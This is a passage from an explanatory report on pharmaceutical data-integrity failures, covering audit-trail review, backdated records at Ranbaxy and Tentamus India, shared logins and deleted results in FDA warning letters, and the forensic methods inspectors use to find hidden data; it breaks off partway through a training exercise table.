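McDowall jokes that reading audit trails on screen gives staff "square eyes" and calls the work thankless. This tedium is a serious objection to relying on such reviews, because a company can require a signature confirming the review and end up with another form that people sign without looking.

Suppose testing one batch takes 60 injections, and the software logs 20 events for each. The reviewer has 1,200 entries to read, nearly all of them routine. At five seconds per entry, that takes 100 minutes. A laboratory that tests 40 batches a month would need about 67 hours of this reading every month. After several months without finding anything, many reviewers will start scrolling to the end and signing. (People who approve requests from AI systems have a similar problem, known as approval fatigue.)

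The usual reply is that nobody should read every entry with equal care. Under review by risk, the reviewer spends the most time on the tests and systems where a false result could do the most harm. Under review by exception, the software picks out unusual events and the reviewer examines only those. In the example above, the software might list every changed sample weight, redrawn baseline, repeated injection and aborted run. If it listed 12, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour.

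This is a better use of a reviewer's time, but it makes the choice of exceptions critical. At Able, a filter that flagged only redrawn baselines would have missed the altered weights, and one that flagged both would still have missed the substituted vials unless it also flagged repeated injections. If an analyst switched the vials before the first injection, the software would have nothing unusual to flag, because it records what the analyst enters, not what is in the vial. Whoever sets the filter decides what the reviewer will never see, so that person should not be responsible for getting batches to pass.

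The company can check the filter by having someone read a random sample of unflagged runs in full. Suppose the reader checks 30 runs and would recognise any manipulation. If staff have manipulated 10 percent of the unflagged runs, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If they have manipulated only 1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent. A sample of this size is therefore reliable only for finding frequent manipulation. The investigators at Able wrote that staff "routinely" resampled, reinjected or reprocessed after failures, so even a modest sample of the electronic files would probably have exposed the practice.

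FDA's guidance offers some support for testing the review itself. It says that a company's approach should ensure that "the reliability of the review is proven", but does not explain how. A company could plant known changes in a set of training records and count how many the filter and the reviewer catch. A signature cannot show that the review is reliable, and neither can a long series of reviews that found nothing, because the records may have been honest or the reviewer may have been inattentive.

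On balance, the reply answers the complaint about volume, but it does not solve the problem of a reviewer who is in on the fraud or a log that staff can tamper with. The investigators at Able were lucky that the company's audit trail had stayed on. McDowall highlights violations from warning letters that FDA sent to International Laboratories Corporation and Mentha & Allied Products in March and April 2025. The violations include analysts being able to delete records, manipulate data and "time travel", his phrase for making work appear to have happened at another time.

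## Backdated and pre-signed records, from Ranbaxy to 2026

Drug makers still keep many records by hand. Faking the date is easier on these than on computer records, because it takes only a pen and a false date in ink looks just like a true one.

A dated signature is meant to prove that a particular person did or watched something at a particular time. The time matters because most checks work only in the right order. A supervisor who confirms that a mixer is clean before the next drug goes in can prevent contamination. Checking a week later is too late, even if the mixer happened to be clean.

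Staff can falsify this proof by backdating (signing late and writing an earlier date), by signing a blank form in advance and leaving someone to fill in the rest, or by writing up work that nobody did.

### How Ranbaxy came under suspicion

Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drug maker, hired Dinesh Thakur, an American-trained engineer, in 2003. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a magazine investigation that draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, describes how Thakur's boss asked him in August 2004 to compare the company's data with its claims to regulators worldwide. Within ten days his team had gathered enough for a report to the chief executive. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000.

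The team also heard that officials had forged and backdated a written procedure, then left it overnight in a "steam room" to make it look old. That story is second-hand, and a former Ranbaxy official disputes other parts of Thakur's account. But the company's own emails also suggest problems with its records. In 2005, when 22 important products made at its Dewas factory needed routine updates to their applications, the head of stability testing there wrote that data were "not available for any of the products".

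Thakur resigned in April 2005 and began writing to regulators that August. FDA staff found him credible and asked for urgent inspections. They advised the inspectors to collect documents on the same day they requested them, because Thakur had said the company "fabricated documents overnight during inspections". The agency still gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were camped out at the factories, producing records that inspectors might want.

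The inspectors who reached the Paonta Sahib factory in February still found serious problems. Earlier inspectors, who had no inside information, had given it a clean result in December 2004.

### Stability tests on the wrong dates

Many of the false dates were in stability tests, which manufacturers use to set expiry dates. The laboratory keeps samples in a chamber at a fixed temperature and humidity and tests some of them at intervals, such as three, six and nine months.

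Suppose a drug starts at 100 percent of its labelled strength and loses one percentage point every three months. Tests at three, six and nine months should give 99, 98 and 97 percent. If the laboratory leaves all the samples in the chamber and tests them together at nine months, it gets 97 percent three times. If it reports those results under the scheduled dates, the drug seems to have stopped deteriorating, although it will reach a lower limit of 95 percent at 15 months.

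Ranbaxy tested samples together and reported the tests as months apart, according to a letter FDA (2009) sent the company about its drug applications. It had also moved hundreds of samples from their chambers to refrigerators to wait for testing. Cold generally slows deterioration, so a short, documented wait might do little harm, but the logbooks did not identify the samples or record how long they had been refrigerated. Ranbaxy later estimated that one group of 67 samples had waited between 2 and 201 days. It had not told FDA about the refrigerators before the inspection.

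Much of the proof came from Ranbaxy's own corrections. In August 2006, replying to a warning letter, it sent FDA revised reports with different test dates from those in its applications. It then kept submitting the old, false dates for two of the drugs in its annual reports. In 2007, the company and a consultant carried out a larger check. They verified 129 of the refrigerated samples, which had produced 171 test reports, and corrected the dates in every report. In applications still awaiting approval, they found 2,257 errors in test dates and 1,385 in test results.

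Some of these were surely clerical mistakes, though FDA does not say how many. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the tests done together, because typing errors would have scattered the dates, and the recorded dates fell on the required intervals. Ranbaxy could point out that all 129 samples had met their specifications, but FDA also found a batch of another product that the company had originally reported as passing an impurity test and that the corrected data showed had failed.

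Even Ranbaxy's corrections were unreliable. The company sent FDA two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Only one set showed that samples had spent up to 116 days in the refrigerator, and some test dates and results differed between the sets. Three people had signed each set, as preparer, checker and approver.

### Signatures of people who were not there

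In March 2008 two FDA inspectors visited Batamandi, a unit that the agency treated as part of the Paonta Sahib site, and compared signatures on its records with the guards' handwritten gate log. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) reports 14 cases in which supervisors had signed for checking or clearing equipment cleaning on days when the log did not show them on site. Four batch records carried the initials of a checker who was absent. In three more, workers had initialled manufacturing steps as their own work, at times after the guards had logged them out.

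Ranbaxy replied that nobody had intended the gate log to be an accurate record of who came and went, but in the same paragraph it used the log to show that one of the employees had been present on other days.

Its explanation for another employee is more believable and more worrying. He thought he could sign for a check without being there, so he had a colleague bring the records to him at the main factory. FDA answered that a second person has to verify the cleaning because people make mistakes while doing it, and that reading the log afterwards does not meet the requirement. He may not have meant to deceive anyone, but the company had let him certify checks for years of a drug's future sales without making sure he understood what a check required.

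FDA also asked why the quality unit had missed all this when it reviewed the batch records. The likeliest reason is that the records agreed with each other, and a reviewer had no cause to walk to the gate. (Comparing records that different people keep for different purposes has since become a standard method.)

The date a blank form was issued can also expose a false signature. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on an FDA letter to another Indian manufacturer, where an analyst had signed a worksheet and dated it July 29, 2011. A second analyst had reviewed it and signed with the same date, but the quality assurance department did not issue the worksheet until July 31. The first analyst admitted backdating it. The inspectors could not have caught him this way if he had chosen a date after the form was issued.

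### The decree and the guilty plea

The FDA blocked imports from Ranbaxy's plants in Paonta Sahib and Dewas in September 2008. In January 2012 the government filed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The government alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, that the company had backdated tests and submitted results "for which no test samples existed". In the decree, Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

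Its guilty plea is therefore better evidence. On May 13, 2013, the subsidiary Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to seven felonies, which Florence, Luce and colleagues (2013), in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, a law firm's summary, break down as follows:

- One count was for selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and mislead. In American law a drug can be adulterated because of how the company made it, even if nobody shows that the tablets were bad.
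- Two counts were for failing to file required reports on time, also with intent to defraud and mislead. Ranbaxy knew in January 2003 that a batch of its acne drug Sotret had failed a stability test and kept distributing it for another 13 months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. The other drug was gabapentin, for epilepsy and nerve pain.
- Four counts were for knowingly making false statements to FDA. These concerned the dates of stability tests on four antibiotics, in annual reports that the company filed in 2006 and 2007.

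Ranbaxy also admitted that outside consultants it had hired told it about manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005. The company did not act on their findings.

The $500 million settlement consisted of a $130 million fine, $20 million in forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims. Thakur, who had filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2007, received about $48.6 million of the civil money. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) calls it the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to then. But FDA had let Ranbaxy keep its exclusive right to launch the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and Eban reports that this brought in $600 million in sales in six months. Unlike at Able, prosecutors charged no executives.

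The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) required more signatures. Every employee who helped generate data for an application had to certify it, as did a new chief data reliability officer. On their own, these certificates would be little use at a company where three people had signed conflicting reports. Other terms were more promising because they let information bypass managers. An outside expert with no other ties to the company had to audit its applications, and employees could report problems anonymously. If the data officer recommended disciplining someone or withdrawing an application, FDA had to be told within five days.

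These measures did not quickly fix the company's problems. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists bans that stopped two more Ranbaxy factories from supplying the American market, Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014. Sun Pharma completed its merger with Ranbaxy in 2015 and received a non-compliance letter about Mohali, under the same decree, in May 2023.

### Tentamus India, 2025 and 2026

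Inspectors at Ranbaxy had to work out from other documents that dates were false, but the manager of Tentamus India, a Hyderabad laboratory that tests medicines for other companies, was seen backdating records during an FDA inspection. FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), a warning letter of March 3, reports that on August 14, 2025, the first day of the inspection, the manager was signing records on the reconciliation of spectrometry analyses and dating them March 6, more than five months earlier. The timing suggests an attempt to fill gaps before the investigator reached them, though FDA does not give a motive.

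The investigator also found five otherwise blank preventive maintenance forms that somebody had already signed under "Performed by" and dated January 9, 2025. FDA does not say whether anyone had done the maintenance. The forms could not have shown this even when completed, because whoever filled them in could have added any details beside the signature. Inspectors had cited the laboratory on several earlier visits for failing to record work when it was done.

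As the inspection began, staff tried to remove two large garbage bags. Inside were torn records, including chromatography results and spreadsheets from a study to validate a test for impurities. The study's official file held only handwritten values, and the original data were in the bags. The laboratory's own procedure prohibited destroying such records. The torn records also met none of the four requirements that WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* adds to the ALCOA criteria: that records be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

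Staff also noted results, changes to methods and deviations from procedure in personal diaries. The laboratory had no rules for controlling or retaining these diaries.

An unofficial audit form dated July 7 recorded that the auditor could not find microbiological sample plates in the incubator where, according to a logbook, someone had put them. The form listed no corrective action, and the finding never entered the quality unit's tracking system. The company first denied using such forms, then said it had last used them a year before. The investigator found eight in a stack of papers in the microbiology manager's office. The manager said senior management had told him not to share any details about audits.

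The unofficial records at Tentamus seem to have been more truthful than the official ones. Somebody had looked for the plates, found them missing and noted it in an unofficial record. A quality unit that read only the official system would not have known the plates were missing.

FDA also says that in September 2023 the laboratory reported microbial colonies "too numerous to count" in a sample. The laboratory later issued two revised reports with a passing count for the same sample and test date, and it had no investigation or documents to justify the change.

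Tentamus replied to the findings in September and October 2025. FDA rejected each reply:

| Finding | The company's reply | FDA's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Torn records and diaries | It had opened an investigation, and the torn validation records did not concern drugs for the United States | The laboratory uses the same procedures, equipment and practices for every product, and it described no immediate steps to stop the destruction or the diaries |
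| Unofficial audits | They were operational checks to strengthen oversight, and it had now written a procedure for them | Staff could still correct problems outside the official system, with no guidance on when they had to use it |
| Changed microbial count | The sample was not for the American market, and the customer had said not to investigate because the test was only for information | A customer's instructions do not override the laboratory's legal duties, and the reply did not address the reissued reports |
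| Backdating and pre-signing | It had suspended the supervisor, and would retrain staff and have outsiders review the extent of backdating | It had not committed to assessing poor documentation across the firm, and had not identified why the problem kept returning |

The last objection seems fair, though it may look harsh because the company had acted against the manager responsible and promised an outside review. One manager's dishonesty does not explain why inspectors kept finding the same thing, or why records from March could still lack signatures in August without anyone raising the alarm.

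FDA asked for interviews with current and former employees, an independent review of all failing results the laboratory had invalidated since 2022, and annual outside audits for at least two years. It also deemed the drugs Tentamus had tested to be adulterated on a second ground, because the laboratory had delayed and limited access to records.

### Late entries and why people backdate instead

An analyst who checks a balance on Monday and notices on Thursday that the signature box is empty can still make an honest record by signing with Thursday's date, marking the entry as late, and explaining when the check took place and what supports it, such as the balance's printout. This is still a lapse, because the record is not contemporaneous, but FDA allows additions to records if the company authorises and properly documents them. The reviewer can see that the entry rests partly on memory and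 decide how much to trust it, which would not be possible if the analyst had written Monday's date.

A late entry can only record a check that took place. The supervisors at Batamandi were absent, so they could not honestly sign for the check, even late. The plant should have recorded that nobody had checked the cleaning, then assessed what that meant for the batch.

Many forms make it harder than it should be to record that something was done late or not at all. Suppose a form has one box for a signature and one for a date, with nowhere to write "late" or "not done", and the quality unit returns any form with an empty box. An employee who admits the gap has to open a deviation report, explain it to a supervisor and perhaps hold up a batch, while backdating takes two seconds. If admitting the gap takes four hours and one backdated signature in a hundred leads to trouble, that trouble would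 have to take up more than 400 hours of the employee's time before honesty became the quicker choice on average. Most people also have scruples, but a company should not design forms that reward people for ignoring them.

A reviewer who writes "signature missing, please complete" can unintentionally encourage the employee to supply whatever makes the form acceptable. It is better to ask, "Was this done, and when?"

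Companies can also go wrong when they try to make recording easier. After the Batamandi inspection, Ranbaxy wrote a procedure that let staff record work on blank paper when they didn't have the authorised form, and copy it onto the form later. FDA rejected this because workers could make a drug without the approved batch record in front of them, and because copying the data was unacceptable. Staff should make late entries on the official record, next to the gap they explain.

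A better form has separate spaces for when the work was done and when the person signed, and a way to record that a check did not happen. A log of human approvals for an AI agent's actions needs the same separation, or an approval given afterwards will look as if it came before the action. Managers then have to accept records that show some late signatures and missed checks. If a laboratory collects 50,000 signatures a year and staff forget one in a thousand, it should have about 50 late entries, and a year with none would be a reason to look for backdating.

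Electronic record systems can stamp the time of signing automatically, which prevents signers from entering a different date if they cannot change the computer's clock.

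## Shared logins and deleted results, 2012 to 2026

A computer's time stamp is reliable only if its clock is accurate, and its record of who did something is useful only if each person has a separate account. FDA has regulated this since 1997 under Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 11 (21 CFR Part 11). The rule requires companies to let only authorised people into systems that hold official records, and to keep an audit trail that preserves the old entry when someone changes it. If staff sign with a username and password, no two people may have the same combination.

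In 2003, FDA announced that it would generally not enforce Part 11's audit trail requirement while it re-examined the rule, and it still described that re-examination as pending in its 2018 guidance. The older manufacturing rules continued to apply, so FDA's warning letters usually cite the provision in those rules that only authorised staff may change records. Some letters cite Part 11, including one excerpted by Ofni Systems about a laboratory whose instrument software had no password, no systematic backup and no audit trail.

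Fifteen years after the rule came out, everybody at Biochem Laboratories, a contract testing company in New Jersey, still used the same username and password. *FDA To Contract Laboratory* (Gaffney, 2012) quotes FDA's complaint that Biochem had also not documented changes to its software or data. *FDA hits lab with warning letter for using one login for all staff* (BioPharma-Reporter, 2012) reports that days after the inspectors left in 2011, the company promised every technician a separate login.

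Over the next few years FDA found weak computer controls at many foreign plants. By late 2014, when it wrote to the Indian manufacturer Cadila, FDA had sent Indian companies 13 letters about data integrity since May 2013, according to Gaffney's *FDA Warns Indian Generics Manufacturer Cadila Over Data Integrity Issues* (2014). In 2015 it sent 15 such letters to companies in India (ten), China (two), and the Czech Republic, Italy and Thailand (one each), according to Unger Consulting's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2016).

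Investigators were still finding the same problem 29 years after the rule. Analysts at Ava Inc. in Willowbrook, Illinois, shared a login for the chromatography instruments that measured impurities, according to FDA's letter of April 14, *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026). On April 10, FDA told a French manufacturer of sterile drugs that some of its equipment did not require a login, in *Fareva Amboise MARCS-CMS 723502* (2026).

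### From a shared account to a passing report

An analyst who wants to hide a failure has to see the result before it becomes official and get rid of it without leaving a trail back to a person, which badly configured software makes easy.

When people share an account, the audit trail can't show which of them did what. Suppose eight analysts log in as "LAB" and one of them deletes a failing result. The audit trail records the time, the file and "LAB", so all eight can deny it. If a test is both run and approved under "LAB", nobody can show that a second person reviewed it. An AI agent working under an employee's login causes the same confusion. In one letter excerpted in Ofni Systems' *Data Integrity*, FDA described a shared account that let analysts rename files, delete original data and change the computer's clock without anyone being able to trace these actions to them.

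Deleting things requires the right permissions. An analyst needs to run samples and calculate results, while an administrator can also remove files, change what the software records and decide what other users may do. At Interpharm Praha, a manufacturer in Prague, the analysts' accounts let them delete results, alter peak areas, and add samples to a run or remove them. An FDA investigator reviewed an audit trail with 8,906 entries there in October 2015. In FDA's *Warning Letter 320-17-02* (2016), the agency gave these minimum counts:

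| What the entry recorded | Number | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst drew a baseline by hand | 3,643 | 41% |
| An analyst deleted a result | 1,441 | 16% |
| An analyst altered the set of samples in a run | 194 | 2% |

These total 5,278 entries, or 59 percent. That figure overstates the misconduct, because some redrawn baselines are legitimate and one awkward peak can produce several entries. The 1,441 deletions are harder to excuse. Staff told the investigator that all these actions were common, and the company had no procedure restricting what users could do. Some of the deletion may have been untidiness, since analysts could delete satisfactory results as well as failing ones, but it still left the quality unit with incomplete files.

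An analyst who can change the computer's clock can also disguise a second attempt as the first. Suppose a sample fails at 2:00. The analyst sets the clock back to 1:55, injects the sample again and saves the new result over the old one. The saved file now has a time that matches the notebook. FDA (2016) told Sri Krishna Pharmaceuticals in Hyderabad that two of its analysts had changed the clock before reanalysing samples. The company blamed a problem with the shape of the original peaks, but its incident reports contained no evidence of one. Another analyst there had deleted eight injections: a blank, six standards and a sample.

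Many laboratories let analysts run trial injections before the official test, supposedly to check the instrument, and analysts could use them to see the result in advance. At Micro Labs, an Indian manufacturer, someone injected one vial three times under the name "TEST" before the reported injections. The data went into a folder called "Trial" on a computer with no audit trail. When the company calculated those results during FDA's inspection in May 2014, an impurity was over the limit. For another product, the laboratory had run a set of samples under slightly different names 14 minutes before the official set, and too little of the drug had dissolved in several of them.

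Micro Labs also injected a vial labelled as the standard three times and reported the third result as the sixth sample. FDA suspected that the vial contained standard solution, in which case the laboratory had measured a liquid of known strength instead of the drug.

Managers at Micro Labs said that trial injections had ended in February 2014, when they approved a new procedure to eliminate them. The audit trail showed another trial injection on March 22, and someone had overwritten the original data. In February, the head of quality control had also signed a note acknowledging that the printed data from one instrument might be incomplete, but the laboratory did not switch on that instrument's audit trail.

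Ofni Systems reproduces a letter to a company whose server had a folder named "Test", from which analysts could delete anything. The folder had no audit trail, so the company could not tell who had injected which samples or when files were deleted. Inspectors use the term "orphan data" for results that exist on a computer but appear in no official report, and they have developed ways to trace them.

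After a trial run, a laboratory can report whichever result it prefers. Apotex Research's Bangalore plant left 2,803 of 44,643 injections, about 6 percent, out of the official data for one product's dissolution tests, according to the letter Unger Consulting reprints. These figures don't show how many of the omitted injections would have failed, because the laboratory had not calculated their results. In a separate stability test, Apotex reported the most favourable of several results and submitted the batch's data to FDA. A supervisor knew about the repeated testing and allowed it.

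Apotex said that an electrical disturbance or a change in pressure had produced a false impurity peak in one failing trial injection, and that the peak did not appear in other batches. That may have been true, but one batch can contain an impurity that others lack, and Apotex gave this explanation only after FDA had found the result. The Medicine Maker's *Violation Without Intent* reports that Apotex had replied to the inspection findings seven times without satisfying the agency.

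Some systems automatically delete a sample's first result. At Ipca Laboratories, someone aborted an injection in June 2013 without giving a reason. When the sample was injected again, the software deleted the original result, and the laboratory reported the passing one, as FDA found from the audit trail.

Ava's analysts did something similar in the 2020s. In one test, they ran two trial injections before a passing result, and the laboratory neither reported nor investigated any that failed. In another, both the trial and the repeat passed, and the laboratory reported the better result. This matters because a drug with 9 parts per million of an impurity against a limit of 10 is more likely to fail before its expiry date than one with 4, and a reviewer who sees only the 4 has no reason to worry. Investigators also found deleted runs in the computer's recycle bin.

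Manufacturers of sterile drugs count the particles in the air where they fill open containers, because particles can carry microbes. At Fareva, operators could change the date on the particle counters and adjust the alarm limits. The counters' memory contained several counts above the limit for the cleanest area, but the batch records contained only passing repeats. Repeating an air count is even less informative than repeating a test on a tablet, because the second count samples different air and cannot show what was over the open containers during the first. Fareva had also lost older data when a contractor erased the counters' memory during calibration, because nobody had backed it up.

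### Ordinary reasons for bad arrangements

Many laboratories share accounts without intending to hide anything. Some software suppliers charge for each user, so sharing one licence among ten analysts saves money. Switching users also takes time. If ten analysts each switch 15 times a day and each switch takes 40 seconds, the laboratory loses 100 minutes a day. A chromatography run can last all night, and the next shift may need access to the screen without stopping the run.

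Old instruments are another reason, since some have no separate user accounts or were never connected to a network. After the inspection, Fareva planned to buy particle counters that send their data to a server and to invest in replacing other old equipment. Sometimes the reason is carelessness. A trade summary headed *FDA Warning Letter* describes an instrument whose password was on a sticker on the laptop. The laptop deleted its data whenever someone shut it down, so the quality unit had no records to review.

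The same arrangement can serve an honest analyst and a dishonest one:

| Arrangement | Ordinary reason | What a dishonest analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one login | It saves licences and time | Delete a result without leaving a name |
| Analysts have administrator rights | Somebody has to fix the software on the night shift | Remove files or switch off the audit trail |
| Anyone can change the clock | It drifts, or summer time begins | Make a repeat look like the original run |
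| Analysts inject a sample as a trial | It checks that the instrument has settled | See the answer before choosing the official run |

Ava told FDA that an operator had broken its rules by failing to record trial injections or tell a supervisor. But the company's procedure for gas chromatography required a trial injection "only for information purposes" and excluded it from the raw data, so an analyst could follow the procedure and still leave a failing result out of the file. For liquid chromatography, Ava had removed the requirement for trial injections in 2022, but analysts kept making them.

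A system suitability test lets a laboratory check its instrument without seeing the batch's result. FDA allows a real sample in that test only if the material is well characterised, comes from a different batch and is covered by a written procedure.

Careless and dishonest arrangements can both make a drug legally adulterated, and FDA does not have to prove a motive. Its guidance also requires companies to investigate suspected falsification fully, "regardless of intent". If analysts can delete results without a trace, an honest laboratory's records look the same as a dishonest one's, so the quality unit has no way to tell whether its own laboratory is honest. That is a reason to apply the same standard to a laboratory that only wanted to save on licences, even if doing so can seem harsh.

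The right remedy depends partly on the company's motives. Separate accounts and a new procedure might be enough for a laboratory that shared a password for convenience, but not for Fareva, where FDA saw what "appears to be data suppression" and objected that the company's only immediate remedy was retraining. New equipment would eventually correct the problem, but operators would use the old counters until then, and the company had not committed to assessing the batches it had already released.

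### Who should hold the administrator's password

In its 2018 guidance, FDA explains that a company using shared logins cannot meet the requirement to link each change to a specific person. The agency accepts read-only shared accounts, so a laboratory can leave a screen open for everyone to view results. A second person who reviews a record still needs an individual account, because the review must also be linked to a specific person.

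FDA recommends giving the administrator role, including any right to alter files and settings, to someone independent of the people responsible for the records' content. It also recommends that companies keep a list of who has which privileges and, where possible, use software to block changes instead of relying on a written ban. The guidance isn't binding on this point, but FDA pushes for the separation in its letters. It asked Ava to explain how it would separate laboratory testing staff from those with administrator rights.

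This is easy for a large company with an IT department. In a laboratory of six people, the only person who understands the software may also run the tests. A manager outside the laboratory or an outside contractor could hold the password and log each use, though the analysts would have to wait for help when something broke.

Moving the rights to another department does not help if that department shares a password too. According to Ofni Systems, FDA wrote to one company whose IT staff used shared logins and could delete or change stored files without identifying themselves. The company had promised to eliminate such weaknesses after an earlier inspection. Another laboratory in Ofni's collection blamed many losses of data on power cuts, instrument faults and disconnected cables, but could not explain why these happened so often. An analyst who can't delete a file may still be able to interrupt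 its recording, though FDA did not accuse anyone of doing so.

An audit trail needs the same protection, because an administrator can turn it on or off. At one plant, staff had turned it on for some systems only the day before the inspection. FDA also found that the plant's chromatography software was set to ignore peaks during four periods of an impurity test, which can leave an impurity out of the calculation.

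Companies often promise to take administrator rights away from analysts, and FDA now checks whether they have. It cited Adamson Analytical Laboratories over these rights in August 2016 and again in August 2021, when FDA (2021) called the problem a repeat violation. Adamson again committed to removing the rights, but the documents it sent as proof showed that it had not put the promised controls in place. In November 2019, inspectors found a shared login on an infrared instrument and unofficial HPLC injections at Tender Corporation, an American maker of over-the-counter products. FDA had made similar observations there in 2016 and 2018, according to the news item *Unofficial HPLC Injections and Shared Common Login lead to an FDA Warning Letter*.

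Creating individual accounts takes an afternoon, but the whole fix takes much longer because it creates more work. Analysts have to work more slowly, somebody has to read the audit trail now that it shows who did what, and failures that used to be deleted start to require investigations. A manager who plans only for the accounts will soon face complaints about the added work, and sharing a password again has no consequences until the next inspection.

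### How often FDA cites data integrity

The clearest official figures on data integrity violations cover three fiscal years and exclude letters to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order. An FDA official, Maan Abduldayem, presented the figures at a conference, as reported in RAPS's *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021*. Consultants and software suppliers publish many other percentages, often without saying which letters they counted.

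| Fiscal year | Warning letters on drug manufacturing | Letters citing data integrity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 99 | 32 | 32% |
| 2020 | 81 | 24 | 30% |
| 2021 | 82 | 5 | 6% |

The small number of data integrity citations in 2021 reflects fewer inspections rather than more honest laboratories. During the pandemic FDA made far fewer visits and wrote most of its letters after testing products, including hand sanitisers, or requesting records by post or email. Testing a sanitiser can show that it contains the wrong alcohol, but not that an analyst deleted a file. Only 26.8 percent of the 2021 letters, or about 22, followed an inspection. If all five data integrity citations came from those letters, the rate was about 23 percent, compared with about 30 percent of inspection-based letters in 2020. With so few letters, chance could easily account for the difference. Abduldayem also concluded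 that in-person inspections are valuable.

Counts for other years are less comparable. Unger Consulting, which has a commercial interest in the subject, counted 50 letters on drug manufacturing in 2015, 27 of them to compounding pharmacies. It prints the text of each letter, so readers can check the count. Excluding compounding pharmacies, as FDA did, leaves 23 letters, of which 15, or 65 percent, involved data integrity. The lower share in 2019 does not mean that violations had halved, because different people classified the letters and FDA had been concentrating on Indian and Chinese suppliers in 2015.

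The mix of companies can change the share even if laboratories behave as before. *Data integrity is ‘biggest issue’ for drug, API firms during inspections* (Craven, 2024) reports that, by May 2024, 88.3 percent of that year's manufacturing letters concerned over-the-counter drugs. Its title quotes an FDA compliance officer on what investigators find in the field. FDAnews' *FDA Officials Highlight Compliance and Warning Letter Trends* reported that another official ranked data integrity first among recent trends in 2017. These officials read the inspection reports, so their opinions are informed, but a ranking cannot show whether the problem is growing.

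More recent totals do not settle the question. FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 314 warning letters about human drugs, more than 125 of them to manufacturers. It groups the manufacturing letters under adulteration, a category that covers both deleted test results and dirty mixers.

Even a consistent series of citations would reflect both how often laboratories hide results and how hard inspectors look for them. Able Laboratories passed several inspections while its software held failing results, so it would have counted as a clean site each time. Separating the two factors would require knowing how many inspections each year included a proper search of the electronic records, and what share of those searches found hidden results.

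## The methods inspectors developed to find hidden data

FDA carried out seven pre-approval inspections of Able Laboratories and found no falsification until an employee in the quality control laboratory contacted its local office, according to McDowall in *Do You Understand FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections*. In response, the agency rewrote its instructions for these inspections, programme 7346.832, according to the trade magazine Spectroscopy (2023). McDowall dates the new version to 2010 and says it took effect only in May 2012 because FDA wanted to train its inspectors first.

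Inspectors used to check that the file a company gave them was complete and consistent. Now they also try to reconstruct what people did from evidence in instruments, storerooms, rubbish and interviews, and check whether the file matches.

### What the instructions ask for

The current version, FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), has been in force since August 10. It requires a data integrity audit in every pre-approval inspection, though the depth depends on what the inspectors find. Inspectors can check the most important data or a random selection rather than every table in the drug application. FDA suggests checking stability, dissolution, dose uniformity and impurity results. Inspectors then compare the summary in the application with the raw files and notebooks at the factory.

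FDA distinguishes factual integrity from contextual integrity. A reported strength of 98.2 percent has factual integrity if the peak area in an original chromatogram works out to 98.2 percent. It has contextual integrity if the rest of the run supports it, with every sample present and no failing results omitted. The results from Able's swapped vials had factual integrity but not contextual integrity.

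FDA also recommends auditing records from outside the laboratory, including shipping records, equipment logs and inventories, because an unexplained loss of ingredients can cast doubt on an application. If a company reports three trial batches of 10 kg each but its storeroom issued 40 kg of ingredients, it may have made a fourth batch that failed. Other warning signs are batches missing from the stability programme, one batch's results reported for another, and reserve tablets that differ in colour or shape from those used in a study. Inspectors should also consider whether the site makes the drug at all, or whether a "shadow factory" makes it without FDA's knowledge.

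When inspectors find a discrepancy, they identify the staff involved and ask what else the company should have reported. If they find a pattern of unreliable data, they have reason to extend the inspection to drugs already on sale. If the data for those drugs are also unreliable, FDA may invoke its Application Integrity Policy, which lets it stop reviewing the company's applications until the company shows that its data are reliable.

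Inspectors in many other countries use PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (PI 041, 2021), which lists what to check for each kind of record. PIC/S intends it for routine inspections, not for visits prompted by serious data problems, which may need forensic experts.

The FDA and PIC/S documents differ on how far remote work can replace a visit. RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections for pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that FDA's 2026 revision puts more emphasis on deciding whether a visit is necessary and on alternatives to visiting. The alternatives include records requests and live remote sessions. PIC/S considers a remote inspection adequate only for assessing how a company manages its data, and says that verifying the data normally requires a visit. FDA has a reasonable case for saving visits for risky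 sites, and doubts about the data can still trigger one. But a company that answers a records request chooses which files to send, so the inspector is again reading what the company presents.

### Tracing every signal to a report

An inspector who starts from a report can check only the tests it mentions. *Forensic Auditing for Data Integrity* (Brewer, 2015), a consultant's slides for an industry conference, recommends starting from the instrument instead. In an end-to-end data trace, the auditor chooses a period, lists every signal the instruments acquired during it, and follows each one until it reaches a final report or turns out to be orphan data. The period should be long enough to cover different instruments, analysts and test methods.

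Singer and Avellanet (2017), in *Dangerous Data*, training slides on finding such problems quickly, give a short exercise. An analyst says that she tested eight samples from lot 250 and that all of them passed. The audit trail contains these entries:

| Lot | Sample | Start time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 17:13:19 |
| 250 | 2 | 17:17:10 |
| 250 | 5 | 18:28:19 |
| 250 | 5 | 18:34:07 |
| 250 | 6 | 18:37:58 |
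| 260 | 7 | 18:41:58 |

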